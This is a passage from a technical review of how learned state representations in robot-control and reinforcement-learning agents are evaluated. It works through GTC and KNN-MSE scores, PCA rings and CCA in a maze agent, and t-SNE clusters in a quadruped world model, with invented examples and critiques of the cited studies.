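*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that an encoder can be ideal for inverse modelling and still not support the best policy. In the proof, the encoder can merge two states without making any action harder to identify, even though a different action leads to reward in each state. A policy trained on the merged state earns half the best possible return. Training the encoder to predict the current reward as well doesn't help, because that reward is the same in both states. The paper also tests a video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit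 but can't move the fruit. With the inverse-model encoder, a decoder recovered the fruit's position with high error, and the policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower score.

In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) use this property deliberately. They train an encoder with an inverse model and a forward model, which predicts the next latent vector from the current one and the action. In one test, a triangle shifted and turned at random. A decoder trained afterwards could redraw the triangle sharply when the recorded actions included the turns. When they included only the shifts, it drew a blurred blob in the right place, because the encoder had kept the position and dropped the orientation. The triangle moved in the same ways in both cases, so the difference came from which movements were recorded as actions.

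Random turns are a harsher test than a stationary target. The forward model can't predict them, so storing the orientation increases its error. A stationary target is easy to predict, and neither loss penalizes the encoder for representing it.

Encoders can partly capture objects that a robot moves indirectly. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, Ivashkov and colleagues trained a model with an inverse loss and found that a linear probe reached an R² of 0.993 for the agent's position, 0.946 for the block's position and only 0.664 for the block's orientation. An otherwise similar model, which replaced the inverse loss with one that pushed the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, reached 0.931 for the orientation. An MLP probe raised the inverse model's orientation score to 0.882, so its latent vectors contained much of the orientation information, but a linear probe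 could not read all of it. The two models still succeeded about equally often at planning on this task.

An autoencoder can also lose the target because the target is small. A target of 10 by 10 pixels fills 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image. If its brightness differs from the floor's by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out adds 100 × 0.25 / 50,176 ≈ 0.0005 to the mean squared error, about as much as a brightness error of 0.022 at every pixel. Raffin and colleagues observed in 2018 that their autoencoders did not reconstruct objects that were too small. On the arm task, the arm and the target are both prominent in the image, which they suggest is why an autoencoder is enough there.

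### GTC and KNN-MSE on six images

With 200 latent coordinates and four true quantities (the robot's x and y and the target's x and y), a full correlation table has 800 entries. Ground truth correlation (GTC) keeps only the largest for each true quantity:

GTCᵢ = maxⱼ |ρ(s̃ᵢ, sⱼ)|

where s̃ᵢ is the i-th true quantity, sⱼ is the j-th latent coordinate and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The mean GTC averages this over the true quantities.

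KNN-MSE starts from the latent space instead. For each image, it finds the k images with the closest latent vectors and measures how far apart the true states are:

KNN-MSE(s) = (1/k) Σ ‖s̃ − s̃′‖²

where the sum runs over the k neighbours s′ of s. The final score is the average over all images, and lower is better.

In this invented example, a robot and a target are on a rail. One encoder uses both of its coordinates for the robot's position, and the other encodes the positions of both the robot and the target.

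| Image | Robot (cm) | Target (cm) | Robot-only encoder | Full encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 30 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

In the robot-only encoder, the robot's position has a correlation of 1 with the first coordinate and 0.96 with the second, so its GTC is 1. Both coordinates take the same values whether the target is at 0 or 30 cm, so the target's GTC is 0. The full encoder has a GTC of 1 for both the robot and the target.

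The robot-only encoder has a mean GTC of 0.5, but this number depends on how many robot quantities the researcher lists. If the robot also had a y-position that the encoder stored equally well, the mean would rise to 0.67, and for an arm with x, y and z it would be 0.75, even though both encoders would still omit the target.

For KNN-MSE with k = 1, the nearest neighbour of image 1 in the robot-only encoder is image 4, at a latent distance of zero. Their true target positions differ by 30 cm, so the squared error is 30² = 900 cm². Every image has the same error, which is therefore the score. In the full encoder, each image's nearest neighbour has the same target position and a robot position that differs by 10 cm, so the score is 100 cm². Choosing neighbours by their true states also gives 100 cm², so no encoder can do better on these six images.

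Suppose somebody records the target's position in decimetres but leaves the robot's in centimetres. The target values become 0 and 3, and the robot-only encoder's score falls from 900 to 9. The full encoder still scores 100, because its neighbours differ only in the robot's position. The robot-only encoder now looks eleven times better than the full encoder, even though it has lost the target. GTC doesn't change, because correlation doesn't depend on units.

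KNN-MSE also depends on the scale of the latent coordinates. If the full encoder's second coordinate were ten times smaller, its target values would be 0 and 0.3. Each image's nearest neighbour would then be the one with the other target, and KNN-MSE would rise to 900, although a linear probe could still recover the target perfectly.

### GTC beside the rewards

Raffin and colleagues reported the following GTC scores, with the average reward per episode after five million training steps.

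| Encoder | Navigation: robot x, y | Target x, y | Reward | Omnibot: robot x, y | Target x, y | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 234.4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 243.7 |
| Supervised | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.70, 0.72 | 213.5 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.61 | 243.9 |
| Random features | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.34, 0.31 | 208.0 | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.42 | 201.5 |
| Robotic priors | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.66 | 6.2 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.54 | −1.1 |
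| Autoencoder | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.23 | 192.6 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.25 | 230.3 |
| SRL Combination | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.33, 0.42 | 183.6 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.22, 0.20 | 216.8 |
| SRL Splits | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.39 | 232.1 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.73 | 237.8 |

On the navigation task, SRL Combination and SRL Splits have nearly the same mean GTC, 0.65 and 0.67, but their rewards differ by almost 50. Judging by the separate scores, Combination represents the robot better and the target worse, which may explain the difference in reward. It is worse only on the target's x-position, and scores slightly higher on y.

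A variant of Splits with an added forward model gives a similar picture. Its scores were 0.99 for both robot coordinates and 0.31 and 0.33 for the target, with a mean of 0.66. After two million steps it earned 159.6, compared with 219.5 for the standard Splits encoder. (The paper's own comparison of variants prints 232.1 for Splits, but that is the reward after five million steps.)

In 2018, Raffin and colleagues called the mean GTC a good indicator of the reward, based on five encoders whose rewards increased with their scores. The omnibot results contradict this, because the autoencoder got a higher reward than Combination despite a lower mean GTC (0.37 versus 0.58).

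The autoencoder's result also shows that an encoder can retain information about the target even when its GTC for the target is low. The policy had no memory and no other input, so without target information it would have driven the same way wherever the target was and could not have earned 230 out of 250. When Raffin and colleagues varied single latent coordinates of an autoencoder, one coordinate moved both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image. GTC is low when coordinates mix quantities in this way, which is also a problem with whitened latent spaces. Even the supervised encoder had a GTC of only 0.60 to 0.73 on the omnibot task, although its policy performed as well as the one that received the true positions.

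GTC can also be too high, because it takes the largest of many correlations. The target has one position per episode, so 20,000 images in episodes of 250 steps contain only 80 target positions. If each of 200 coordinates took an unrelated random value in every episode, the largest correlation with the target's x-position would typically be about 0.3. Coordinates that vary within an episode would lower this figure, but a target score of 0.2 or 0.3 is still weak evidence of whether the representation encodes the target.

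Random features from an untrained network had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with the robot's position, higher than those of the trained autoencoder. Correlations of that size may therefore reflect what any convolutional network preserves from a simple image, even without training.

Adding reward prediction to the autoencoder raised its target scores on the navigation task from 0.24 and 0.23 to 0.70 and 0.46. This is consistent with the theoretical result, which shows only that reward prediction can fail to preserve the necessary information. In this task, predicting the reward requires knowing whether the robot is at the target, which depends on both positions.

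Target scores did not predict reward on every task. On the arm task, the supervised encoder had the highest target scores, 0.94 and 0.84, but its reward fell from 4.0 after one million steps to 3.1 after five million. Random features reached 4.1. Raffin and colleagues describe a good GTC as "sufficient to succeed in RL but not necessary", but this result casts doubt on whether it is sufficient.

A good encoder often helped mainly by speeding up learning. On the navigation task, a policy trained directly on pixels earned a reward of 136.3 after one million steps, while one using Splits earned 205.5. After five million steps they were nearly equal, at 231.5 and 232.1. The pixels already contained the target's position, and the encoder made it easier to use.

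### KNN-MSE when the target moves

Raffin and colleagues also calculated KNN-MSE for the mobile robot with a static target and with a random one. The true state was the robot's position in the static case and its position relative to the target in the random case.

| Latent vectors from | Static target | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.0099 | 0.0164 |
| Inverse model | 0.0191 | 0.7703 |
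| Autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.7213 |
| Robotic priors | 0.0200 | 0.0900 |

The inverse model's score is about twice the true state's score when the target is static and 47 times the true state's score when the target moves. This is the clearest sign in either paper that the inverse model alone leaves out the target, a problem that testing only the static task would have missed.

The autoencoder's score is almost as bad, although the policies trained on autoencoders must have used some target information. The scaling problem from the invented example may explain this. The target may vary too little in the latent vector to affect which images are neighbours. The policy is less affected because Raffin and colleagues rescaled each coordinate by a running mean and standard deviation before the policy received them.

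The robotic priors have the best KNN-MSE score of any learned encoder with a random target, yet they earned almost no reward. Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017), who introduced KNN-MSE in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, described the likely cause. They trained encoders on 26 recordings of a simulated robot whose second arm stayed still within each recording but changed position between recordings. The priors produced a separate cluster for each of the 26 recordings. In such a latent space, an image's nearest neighbours come from its own episode and so share its target. Excluding neighbours from the same episode would remove this advantage.

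Raffin and colleagues attribute the priors' failure to a representation that doesn't encode the target's position. Their GTC scores are at least as consistent with a latent vector that mainly identifies the episode, since the robot's position scored 0.20 or less and the target's scored 0.41 or more.

KNN-MSE scores are also hard to compare between data sets. Lesort and colleagues found that an encoder trained on true positions scored 0.185 on a mobile robot, close to the 0.172 scored by the true positions. An encoder trained with the priors had a similar score, 0.196, on a set of arm images with random colours, but the true positions scored 0.022 on that set. Both groups reported the score of the true states beside each result, which lets readers see this difference.

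A related measure, NIEQA (normalisation independent embedding quality assessment), tolerates some changes of scale. In *A new embedding quality assessment method for manifold learning*, Zhang, Ren and Zhang (2011) compare each small neighbourhood in the original data with the same points in the new representation. They rotate and shift the new points and stretch each axis separately to match the originals as closely as possible, then measure the remaining error. A second, global score does the same for landmark points spread across the data. In their example, rescaling the two axes of a rectangle of points replaced four of one point's ten nearest neighbours but left the arrangement otherwise intact. Because NIEQA allows for such rescaling, it would give the full encoder a perfect score against the true states even after the encoder's target coordinate shrank tenfold. Lesort and colleagues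 found that KNN-MSE mostly ranked encoders in the same order as NIEQA and took much less computation.

### What a coloured plot leaves out

The 2018 software includes a clickable scatter plot coloured by reward, and uses PCA when the latent space has more than three dimensions. A plot of the robot-only encoder from the invented example would look perfect if coloured by the robot's position. If coloured by the target's position, it would show only three dots, each in whichever colour the software drew last, because every image lies at the same point as another image with a different target.

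KNN-MSE detects this overlap because it compares the true states of images that lie close together in the latent space. It also measures distance in all 200 dimensions, not just the two plotted. GTC can detect a target encoded in a low-variance coordinate, which would barely show in the first two principal components. It also scores each true quantity separately, so there is no need to choose one to colour the plot by.

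A plot can still reveal problems that these measures miss, such as one cluster per episode. In an example from Lesort and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of an image looked right, but a plot of the whole latent space showed rewarded and unrewarded positions mixed together.

### What the 2025 survey recommends

For cases where the true states are available, Echchahed and Castro list probes evaluated on a separate test set, KNN-MSE, NIEQA, and a test of whether different factors occupy different parts of the representation. They do not list GTC. If the target is placed at random, the probe should be tested on episodes with new target positions, and the target should be scored separately.

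When the true states are unavailable, the most common test is the reward a policy earns. Echchahed and Castro warn that this test is slow and that its results vary between random seeds and depend on the learning algorithm. They also describe linear probes that predict the current reward and an expert's next action from frozen latent vectors, and report that the probes' scores correlated strongly with later performance on control tasks. The action probe is well suited to detecting a missing target. If two images show the robot in the same place but the target on opposite sides, the expert moves in opposite directions, and no probe can predict both moves from a latent vector that encodes only the robot's position.

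They also advise researchers to compare methods in terms of the environment's properties instead of claiming that one method is best overall. For these tasks, the relevant properties include how much of the image the target fills, whether it moves between episodes and whether the robot can move it.

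## A maze agent: rings coloured by direction and distance to goal

In the robot tasks of the previous section, one camera image showed both the robot and the target, so the encoder only had to preserve what was visible. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) studies an agent that rarely sees its goal. The agent moves through a maze of 10 by 10 cells and observes only the 3 by 3 block around it. If its latent vector encodes the goal's direction or distance, most of that information has to come from memory.

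Li and Liu concluded that the agent builds an internal model of direction and distance. Their evidence was PCA plots containing rings, a correlation analysis and a set of interventions. Latent vectors recorded along a repeated route tend to form a ring under PCA whatever they encode, so a ring alone doesn't show that the agent represents direction.

### The agent and its recorded states

Obstacles fill about 30% of each random maze, and the agent can move up, right, down or left. Its network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which at every step combines the new observation with a vector from the previous step. This vector, called the hidden state, has 128 numbers and is the latent vector in this study. A linear layer turns it into four scores, one for each action.

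When the agent reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start without resetting its hidden state, so the agent can use what it has learned to take a shorter route. Li and Liu trained the network with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, they tested 100,000 slightly altered copies on 200 new mazes and moved the weights towards the copies with the shortest final routes. The trained agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen mazes, and its final routes scored 0.92 for optimality.

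The hidden state must therefore store something useful about each maze. It might store the agent's position relative to the goal or a list of turns, and good performance is consistent with either.

Hidden states recorded while the agent explored would have included data from poor routes, so Li and Liu let the agent repeat a route until its position and hidden state returned to nearly the same values on every round. They also used cyclic stimulation, in which they disconnected the network from the maze and repeatedly fed it the observations from one good route, starting from many random hidden states. They kept only the runs in which the network produced the same actions as on the real route.

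Both procedures make the data periodic. Cyclic stimulation also selects states by their actions, and the later analysis compares those states with images of the path the actions trace, so some of the agreement results from how the states were selected.

### What the ring plots show

Li and Liu normalised the hidden states, projected them onto two or three principal components, and often saw a ring or a smooth curve. They write that when they coloured the points by direction, similar directions lay on the same arc, and that distance to the goal sometimes corresponded to inner and outer bands.

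The colours in the published plot of hidden states mark different segments or trials, so the plot doesn't show these gradients. The only ring with points coloured by angle comes from the path images, which Li and Liu computed without the network. They don't report the explained variance for either ring.

Even a clear gradient would be hard to interpret, because a network that only counted its steps would produce the same picture. On a shortest route of 14 steps, the remaining distance falls by one with each step, from 14 to 0, so colouring the points by remaining distance is the same as colouring them by time.

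Direction has a similar problem. The action scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so the states in which the agent moves up must differ from those in which it moves right. This is true of any network that produces the correct actions, whether or not it has a map.

### Why a random walk looks orderly under PCA

Suppose a latent vector moves one unit at a time, and each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones. After three steps it has visited four points. PCA gives them these scores:

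| Point | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The points form a U, and the two components explain 68% and 20% of the variance. The vector never reversed direction, and no two steps had anything in common, so the U comes only from the order of the points.

A long random walk behaves in the same way, because random steps are nearly at right angles to one another when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the effect of PCA on such a walk in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors.

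If each step has length one, the dot product of the walk's positions at times s and t is about min(s, t), because the positions share their first min(s, t) steps and the remaining steps are at right angles to everything else. The PCA scores over time are eigenvectors of the matrix of these dot products, after centring.

Apart from one entry at the edge, the inverse of the table has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side, so multiplying a sequence by it gives the sequence's second differences with the sign reversed. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so the table's eigenvectors are sequences whose second differences are proportional to the sequences themselves. These are sines and cosines. Centring and the free ends of the walk leave only the cosines cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps and k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

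For the k-th cosine, the second-difference matrix has the eigenvalue 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], which is close to (πk/n)² when n is large. The variance along component k is the inverse of this, so it is proportional to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, which makes the explained variance

ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

or 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the formula. The steps don't have to be equal in size or equally likely in every direction, as long as they average to zero and vary in many more dimensions than there are steps.

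Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1. Other pairs of components give other smooth curves from the same family, the Lissajous curves. The first two components hold 76% of the variance even though this walk has no preferred direction, so high explained variance does not show that the data are nearly two-dimensional.

### Closed loops give rings

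A random walk that must end where it began has no first or last point, so after centring, the dot product of two positions depends only on how far apart they are around the loop. In a table of these dot products, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A table with this pattern is called circulant. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the circulant version of their step matrix describes a closed random walk exactly.

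The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines that complete whole cycles, and they come in pairs whose two members have equal variance. The first pair, cos(2πt/n) and sin(2πt/n), traces a circle. By the same sum as before, each component of the first pair explains 3/π² ≈ 30% of the variance, and each component of the second explains 7.6%.

A hidden state that moved at random and returned to its starting point would appear as a ring in the first two components, and the angle around the ring would correspond to the time since the loop began. This result assumes that the hidden state has more dimensions than the loop has steps. That is reasonable for one loop of the maze agent, which has 128 dimensions and probably needs at most a few dozen steps for a good route.

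The argument applies to one loop at a time. Unrelated loops would lie in different planes, so PCA on all of them together would not normally show a single tidy ring. If routes through many different mazes fell on the same ring, with each direction always at the same angle, that would be good evidence of a shared code. However, Li and Liu do not state how many mazes a single ring plot covers, and feeding the agent the same set of observations repeatedly could also produce the same loop many times.

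Cyclic stimulation makes closed curves likely for another reason. Li and Liu estimated Lyapunov exponents, which are positive when small disturbances to the state grow and negative when they die out. The largest exponent was about −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random GRU. If disturbances reliably die out, a network given a repeating input settles into a repeating response, which traces a closed curve. The random GRU doesn't settle, so if it fails to produce a ring, the reason may be its instability rather than its lack of training on the maze. A random network with its weights scaled down until it settles would be a fairer comparison.

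The trained network may also converge slowly. If the exponent is per step, a value of −0.004 means that a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve. Li and Liu's text gives a range of −0.1 to −0.4 for mature cycles, which would mean halving in two to seven steps.

### The same shapes in genetics and neuroscience

Geneticists ran into this problem earlier. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that similar patterns arise whenever genetic similarity falls with distance. The components are cosines when populations are evenly spaced along a line, so plotting the first two against each other gives a horseshoe, and they are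 pairs of sines and cosines when populations are arranged around a circle.

Their test on real data used the greenish warbler, a bird that lives in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The two populations that meet in Siberia don't interbreed, so in genetic terms the ring has two ends. PCA on 62 genetic markers gave a horseshoe rather than a closed ring. The first component followed each bird's position along the range, and the second followed its distance from the middle. These components tracked real quantities, although smoothness alone was enough to produce them.

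For populations on a two-dimensional grid, the first two components are usually perpendicular gradients across the map, and the next two are shaped like a saddle and a mound. Similarly, if a robot explores a whole room and its latent vectors become less similar as the distance between positions grows, one of the first few components may rise or fall steadily from the centre of the room outwards. If the target is in the centre, that component would correlate strongly with target distance.

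*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes the general effect. A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that PCA returns oscillating components when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of each other. Both kinds of signal are common in recordings of brains and behaviour.

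In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) compared this pattern with the embeddings of a network trained on data about atomic nuclei. The first two components separated even proton numbers from odd ones, so neighbouring numbers were placed apart. Smoothness would have put them together, so this structure needs another explanation.

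A ring can also be a real feature of the activity but be unrelated to heading. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* reports a ring in recordings from a brain region important for navigation. The study used the angle around the ring, in the plane of the first two principal components, to track how far the activity had progressed through a repeating sequence.

### Path images and canonical correlation

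Li and Liu accepted that matching rings in two plots were not enough, so they looked for a way to compare hidden states with behaviour in all dimensions. They turned each path into a 21 by 21 pixel grey image called a Ridge representation. Each pixel's brightness is the largest value of max(0, α − βd) over all points on the path, where d is the pixel's distance from the point, α sets the peak brightness and β sets the rate of fading. The path appears as a bright ridge, and similar paths give similar images.

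PCA on these images also produced a ring, with the path's direction changing steadily around it. The circulant argument explains why. If paths leave the start evenly in all directions, the similarity of two images depends mostly on the angle between their paths, so the first two components are the cosine and sine of direction. The ring does represent direction here, because direction is what varies. But its resemblance to the ring of hidden states is weak evidence, since all circles have the same shape. For stronger evidence, the same path would have to fall at corresponding angles on both rings.

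Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) tests for that kind of match. Let X hold the hidden states, one per row, and let Y hold the corresponding path images. CCA finds weights a and b that make the correlation between Xa and Yb as large as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

This is the first canonical mode. Each later mode maximises the same correlation among combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When Y has only one column, ρ₁² is the R² of a linear probe on its training data, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.64.

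Li and Liu report that each of the first ten modes had a correlation above 0.8. This is a stronger result than the ring, because the ring's axes were found by PCA without using behaviour. But CCA doesn't account for variance, so a mode can have a correlation of 0.9 while explaining only a tiny part of the differences between images. Ten high correlations therefore don't show how much of a path can be predicted from the hidden state.

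Li and Liu also plotted hidden states and path images together in the canonical coordinates, where the two clouds of points nearly coincide. CCA is designed to find coordinates in which they coincide, so the plots mostly repeat the correlations. With both coordinates scaled to unit variance, the typical gap between matched points is √(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.45 standard deviations at ρ = 0.9. Li and Liu got the closest matches by first averaging the points within local neighbourhoods, which removes much of the remaining disagreement.

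### Were the correlations computed on held-out data?

CCA has many weights to adjust and can find high correlations in noise. For large sets of independent random data, the highest correlation is close to

√(x(1 − y)) + √(y(1 − x))

where x and y are the numbers of features in the two sets, each divided by the number of samples. Li and Liu's workflow lists 4,000 samples, 128 neural features and 441 pixels. That gives x = 0.032 and y = 0.110, and a correlation of 0.50 from noise alone.

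Hidden states recorded along repeated loops are far from independent, so 4,000 of them may carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. With 1,000 independent samples, the formula gives 0.89 for the first mode and about 0.84 for the tenth. Ten modes above 0.8 could then appear even if the hidden states and paths were unrelated.

Scoring the fitted weights on new mazes would show whether fitting too many weights had biased the result, but Li and Liu don't describe doing this. Their "cross-validation" meant repeating the whole procedure, including the fitting, with other mazes, training phases and stimulation conditions, so the same bias would reappear each time.

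The bias may be smaller than this, because they report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for their random-network baseline, well below the 0.50 expected from noise with all the features included. Their description of the method is inconsistent about whether CCA runs on the full hidden states and images, as in the main text, or after PCA has reduced both, as in the workflow diagram. If PCA had cut each set to between 10 and 40 components, noise in 4,000 independent samples would give the reported 0.1 to 0.2. With 40 components on each side, noise would reach 0.8 only if the samples were equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If PCA did come first, the trained network's correlations are probably not just an effect of too many features, though a small number of heavily repeated loops could still inflate them.

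### A baseline that only gets the actions right

Li and Liu's other baseline is more informative. They constrained part of a random network's hidden state to produce specified actions and filled the remaining dimensions with random values. The correlations were strong in the first few modes but fell rapidly from the fourth mode onwards.

A three-dimensional plot of the first three modes therefore shows the part of the result that a network can achieve just by producing the right actions. There may be three such modes because the choice of action depends only on the differences between the four action scores, and only three of those differences are independent. Since a path is the sum of the agent's moves, a hidden state that determines the next move also contains some information about the path's general direction.

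Li and Liu noted that the baseline matched the coarse structure but missed the finer patterns, so the case for richer spatial knowledge depends on modes four to ten. But the baseline's other dimensions were random, whereas a trained network's memory usually changes gradually along a route. A better baseline would produce the right actions and contain dimensions that count steps or change smoothly. A step counter alone would correlate with path length, because longer paths light up more pixels.

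### What the interventions add

Li and Liu tested whether the agent uses the dimensions that CCA picked out. They changed its hidden state by injecting states from the best-performing route, then measured how many steps the agent took to settle on a successful route.

| Hidden state | Most common convergence time |
|---|---|
| Normal run | about 250 steps |
| Injected state from the best route | about 50 steps |
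| Injected state, other dimensions randomised | about 50 steps |
| Injected state, CCA dimensions randomised | about 250 steps |

This is much better evidence that the information is used than a plot or a correlation, because the CCA dimensions were enough to produce the speed-up and the remaining dimensions alone were not.

However, the experiment doesn't identify what those dimensions hold. By design, the hidden state carries knowledge of the maze from one attempt to the next. An agent given the state from a solved route can skip most of its exploration, whether that state contains a map, the direction of the goal or a list of turns. CCA is also likely to select the dimensions that drive the action scores, so randomising them may disturb the actions directly.

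The size of the reported damage is also unclear. Li and Liu write in the introduction that perturbing the important dimensions doubled path length and halved success, and later that performance "collapses". But the convergence times show a milder effect. Randomising the CCA dimensions cancelled the benefit of the injection and returned the agent to its normal speed.

A more specific intervention would move the hidden state around the ring. If the angle encodes the direction of the goal, a quarter turn in the plane of the ring should make the agent turn 90° from its previous course, at least in an open area. If bands of the ring encode distance, moving the state outwards should make the agent behave as if the goal were further away, without changing its heading. We would not expect either result if the hidden state encoded a list of turns instead.

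### Controls for time-ordered data

The simplest control is to hold out whole trajectories, as with episodes of robot video. For the maze agent, this means fitting PCA, CCA or a probe on some mazes and scoring it on others, keeping all repetitions of a route on the same side of the split.

A second control estimates how high the score would be if the latent vectors and the physical quantity were unrelated. Shuffling individual labels doesn't work well for this because it destroys their smoothness as well as their link to the latent vectors. Two unrelated random walks typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.5, regardless of length, compared with about 0.03 for two lists of 1,000 independent numbers. Almost any smooth sequence would therefore score higher than a shuffled one. Economists have long known about this problem in slowly changing data, and *Spurious Relationships in High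 Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) found that it is serious in systems with many such series.

Shifting the labels in time keeps their smoothness. The researcher moves the sequence of headings by a random number of steps, wraps the end round to the beginning and refits the probe, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The score with the true alignment should be higher than nearly all the scores with shifted headings.

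Shifting fails on a single repeated loop, though. Suppose the agent turns evenly through a full circle on each round, so that its heading is θ = 2πt/n, and its hidden state stores only the time, as cos(2πt/n) and sin(2πt/n). A linear probe predicts sin θ and cos θ perfectly. After a shift of δ, the sine label becomes

sin(θ + δ) = sin θ cos δ + cos θ sin δ

which is still a linear combination of the two coordinates. The probe reaches an R² of 1 for every shift. This correctly shows that one loop can't separate heading from time, but the researcher needs different routes to find out which of them the state encodes.

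A staircase route would be a good way to separate direction of movement from progress along the route. The agent alternates between right and up, so a hidden state that encodes direction should jump back and forth between two regions, while one that encodes progress should move steadily around the ring. To separate straight-line distance to the goal from the number of steps left, the route could include a detour on which the agent first moves away from the goal. The straight-line distance then rises while the number of steps left falls.

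Surrogate sequences are artificial latent vectors with the same smoothness as the real ones. One way to make them is to split each coordinate's time series into frequencies with a Fourier transform, keep the strength of every frequency, randomise its phase and transform back. Using independent random phases for each coordinate breaks the relationships between coordinates, so these surrogates show how often PCA would produce a ring from smoothness alone. Using the same random phases for all coordinates preserves their covariances, and therefore the principal components and explained variances, so these surrogates test only whether the link between the latent vectors and the label is stronger than chance. Neither version helps with a single pure cycle, because changing its phase only shifts it in time.

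PCA can also be modified to account for this smoothness. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance, so that the components describe the remaining variation. The method was designed for genetic maps. Applied to a robot's learned representation, it could remove a real code for position along with the artefact, because a good code for position also varies smoothly in space.

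For the maze agent, the most useful extra control would be to compare only states that lead to the same action, such as all the states in which the agent is about to move right. If a probe trained on those states could still predict the direction and distance of the goal in new mazes, the hidden state would contain spatial information beyond the next move.

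## A legged-robot world model: reading clusters in t-SNE plots

The maze agent's rings came from PCA. With t-SNE, researchers more often see clusters, and tend to take these as a sign that the network groups situations by meaning.

This habit goes back to research on video-game agents. In 2015 a team at DeepMind published a t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer of its deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play Atari games from the screen. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned such plots into a method. They recorded 120,000 game states with 512 features each, reduced these to 50 dimensions with PCA and then ran t-SNE. They coloured the points by quantities such as the player's position and the number of lives left. They concluded from the clusters and the agent's moves between them that DQN groups game states in a hierarchy.

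Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that these clusters may reflect only similar pixels, because Atari games have fixed scenes and states with the same meaning usually look alike. There are a few exceptions. In Seaquest, as Zahavy and colleagues note, a handful of pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver, which decides whether surfacing refills the air or costs a life. A map that separated those two kinds of state would be hard to explain by similar pixels alone.

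Zhang and colleagues switched to Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels. In one of them, CoinRun, a standard agent's features formed no clear clusters under t-SNE. Clusters appeared when they added a clustering module to the agent, but the module's loss also packs the features more densely, so the clusters are partly a product of the training. The t-SNE maps also changed greatly when they used a new random seed or half as many states.

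### Eight robots in one latent space

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) draws bolder conclusions from the same kind of plot. It introduces the Quadrupedal World Model (QWM), a network that predicts how a four-legged robot's state and reward will change after each action. A single QWM covers eight robots: three versions of the ANYmal, four Unitree robots (A1, Go1, Go2 and the much heavier B2) and Boston Dynamics' Spot. A policy learns to walk by training on QWM's predictions.

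At every step, QWM receives 48 numbers that include the robot's velocity, joint angles and commands, and ten more that describe the robot's body, such as limb lengths, mass and motor strength. It receives no camera images. It keeps two latent vectors. The recurrent state h has 512 numbers and carries memory from step to step. The stochastic state z has 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values, and summarises the current observation.

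To study the latent space, the researchers recorded 128 walks of 32 steps for each robot, 32,768 states in all. They joined h and z into one vector for each state and ran t-SNE on the vectors with a perplexity of 40 for 1,000 iterations. Each robot's states formed one or more separate clusters with almost no overlap. Within the clusters, forward speed, turning speed and joint activity all changed smoothly. The clusters for the three ANYmals were next to one another, as were those for the three small Unitree robots.

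The separate islands are good evidence that most states have near neighbours from the same robot. To confirm this directly, one could count how many of each state's 40 nearest latent vectors in the full space belong to the same robot.

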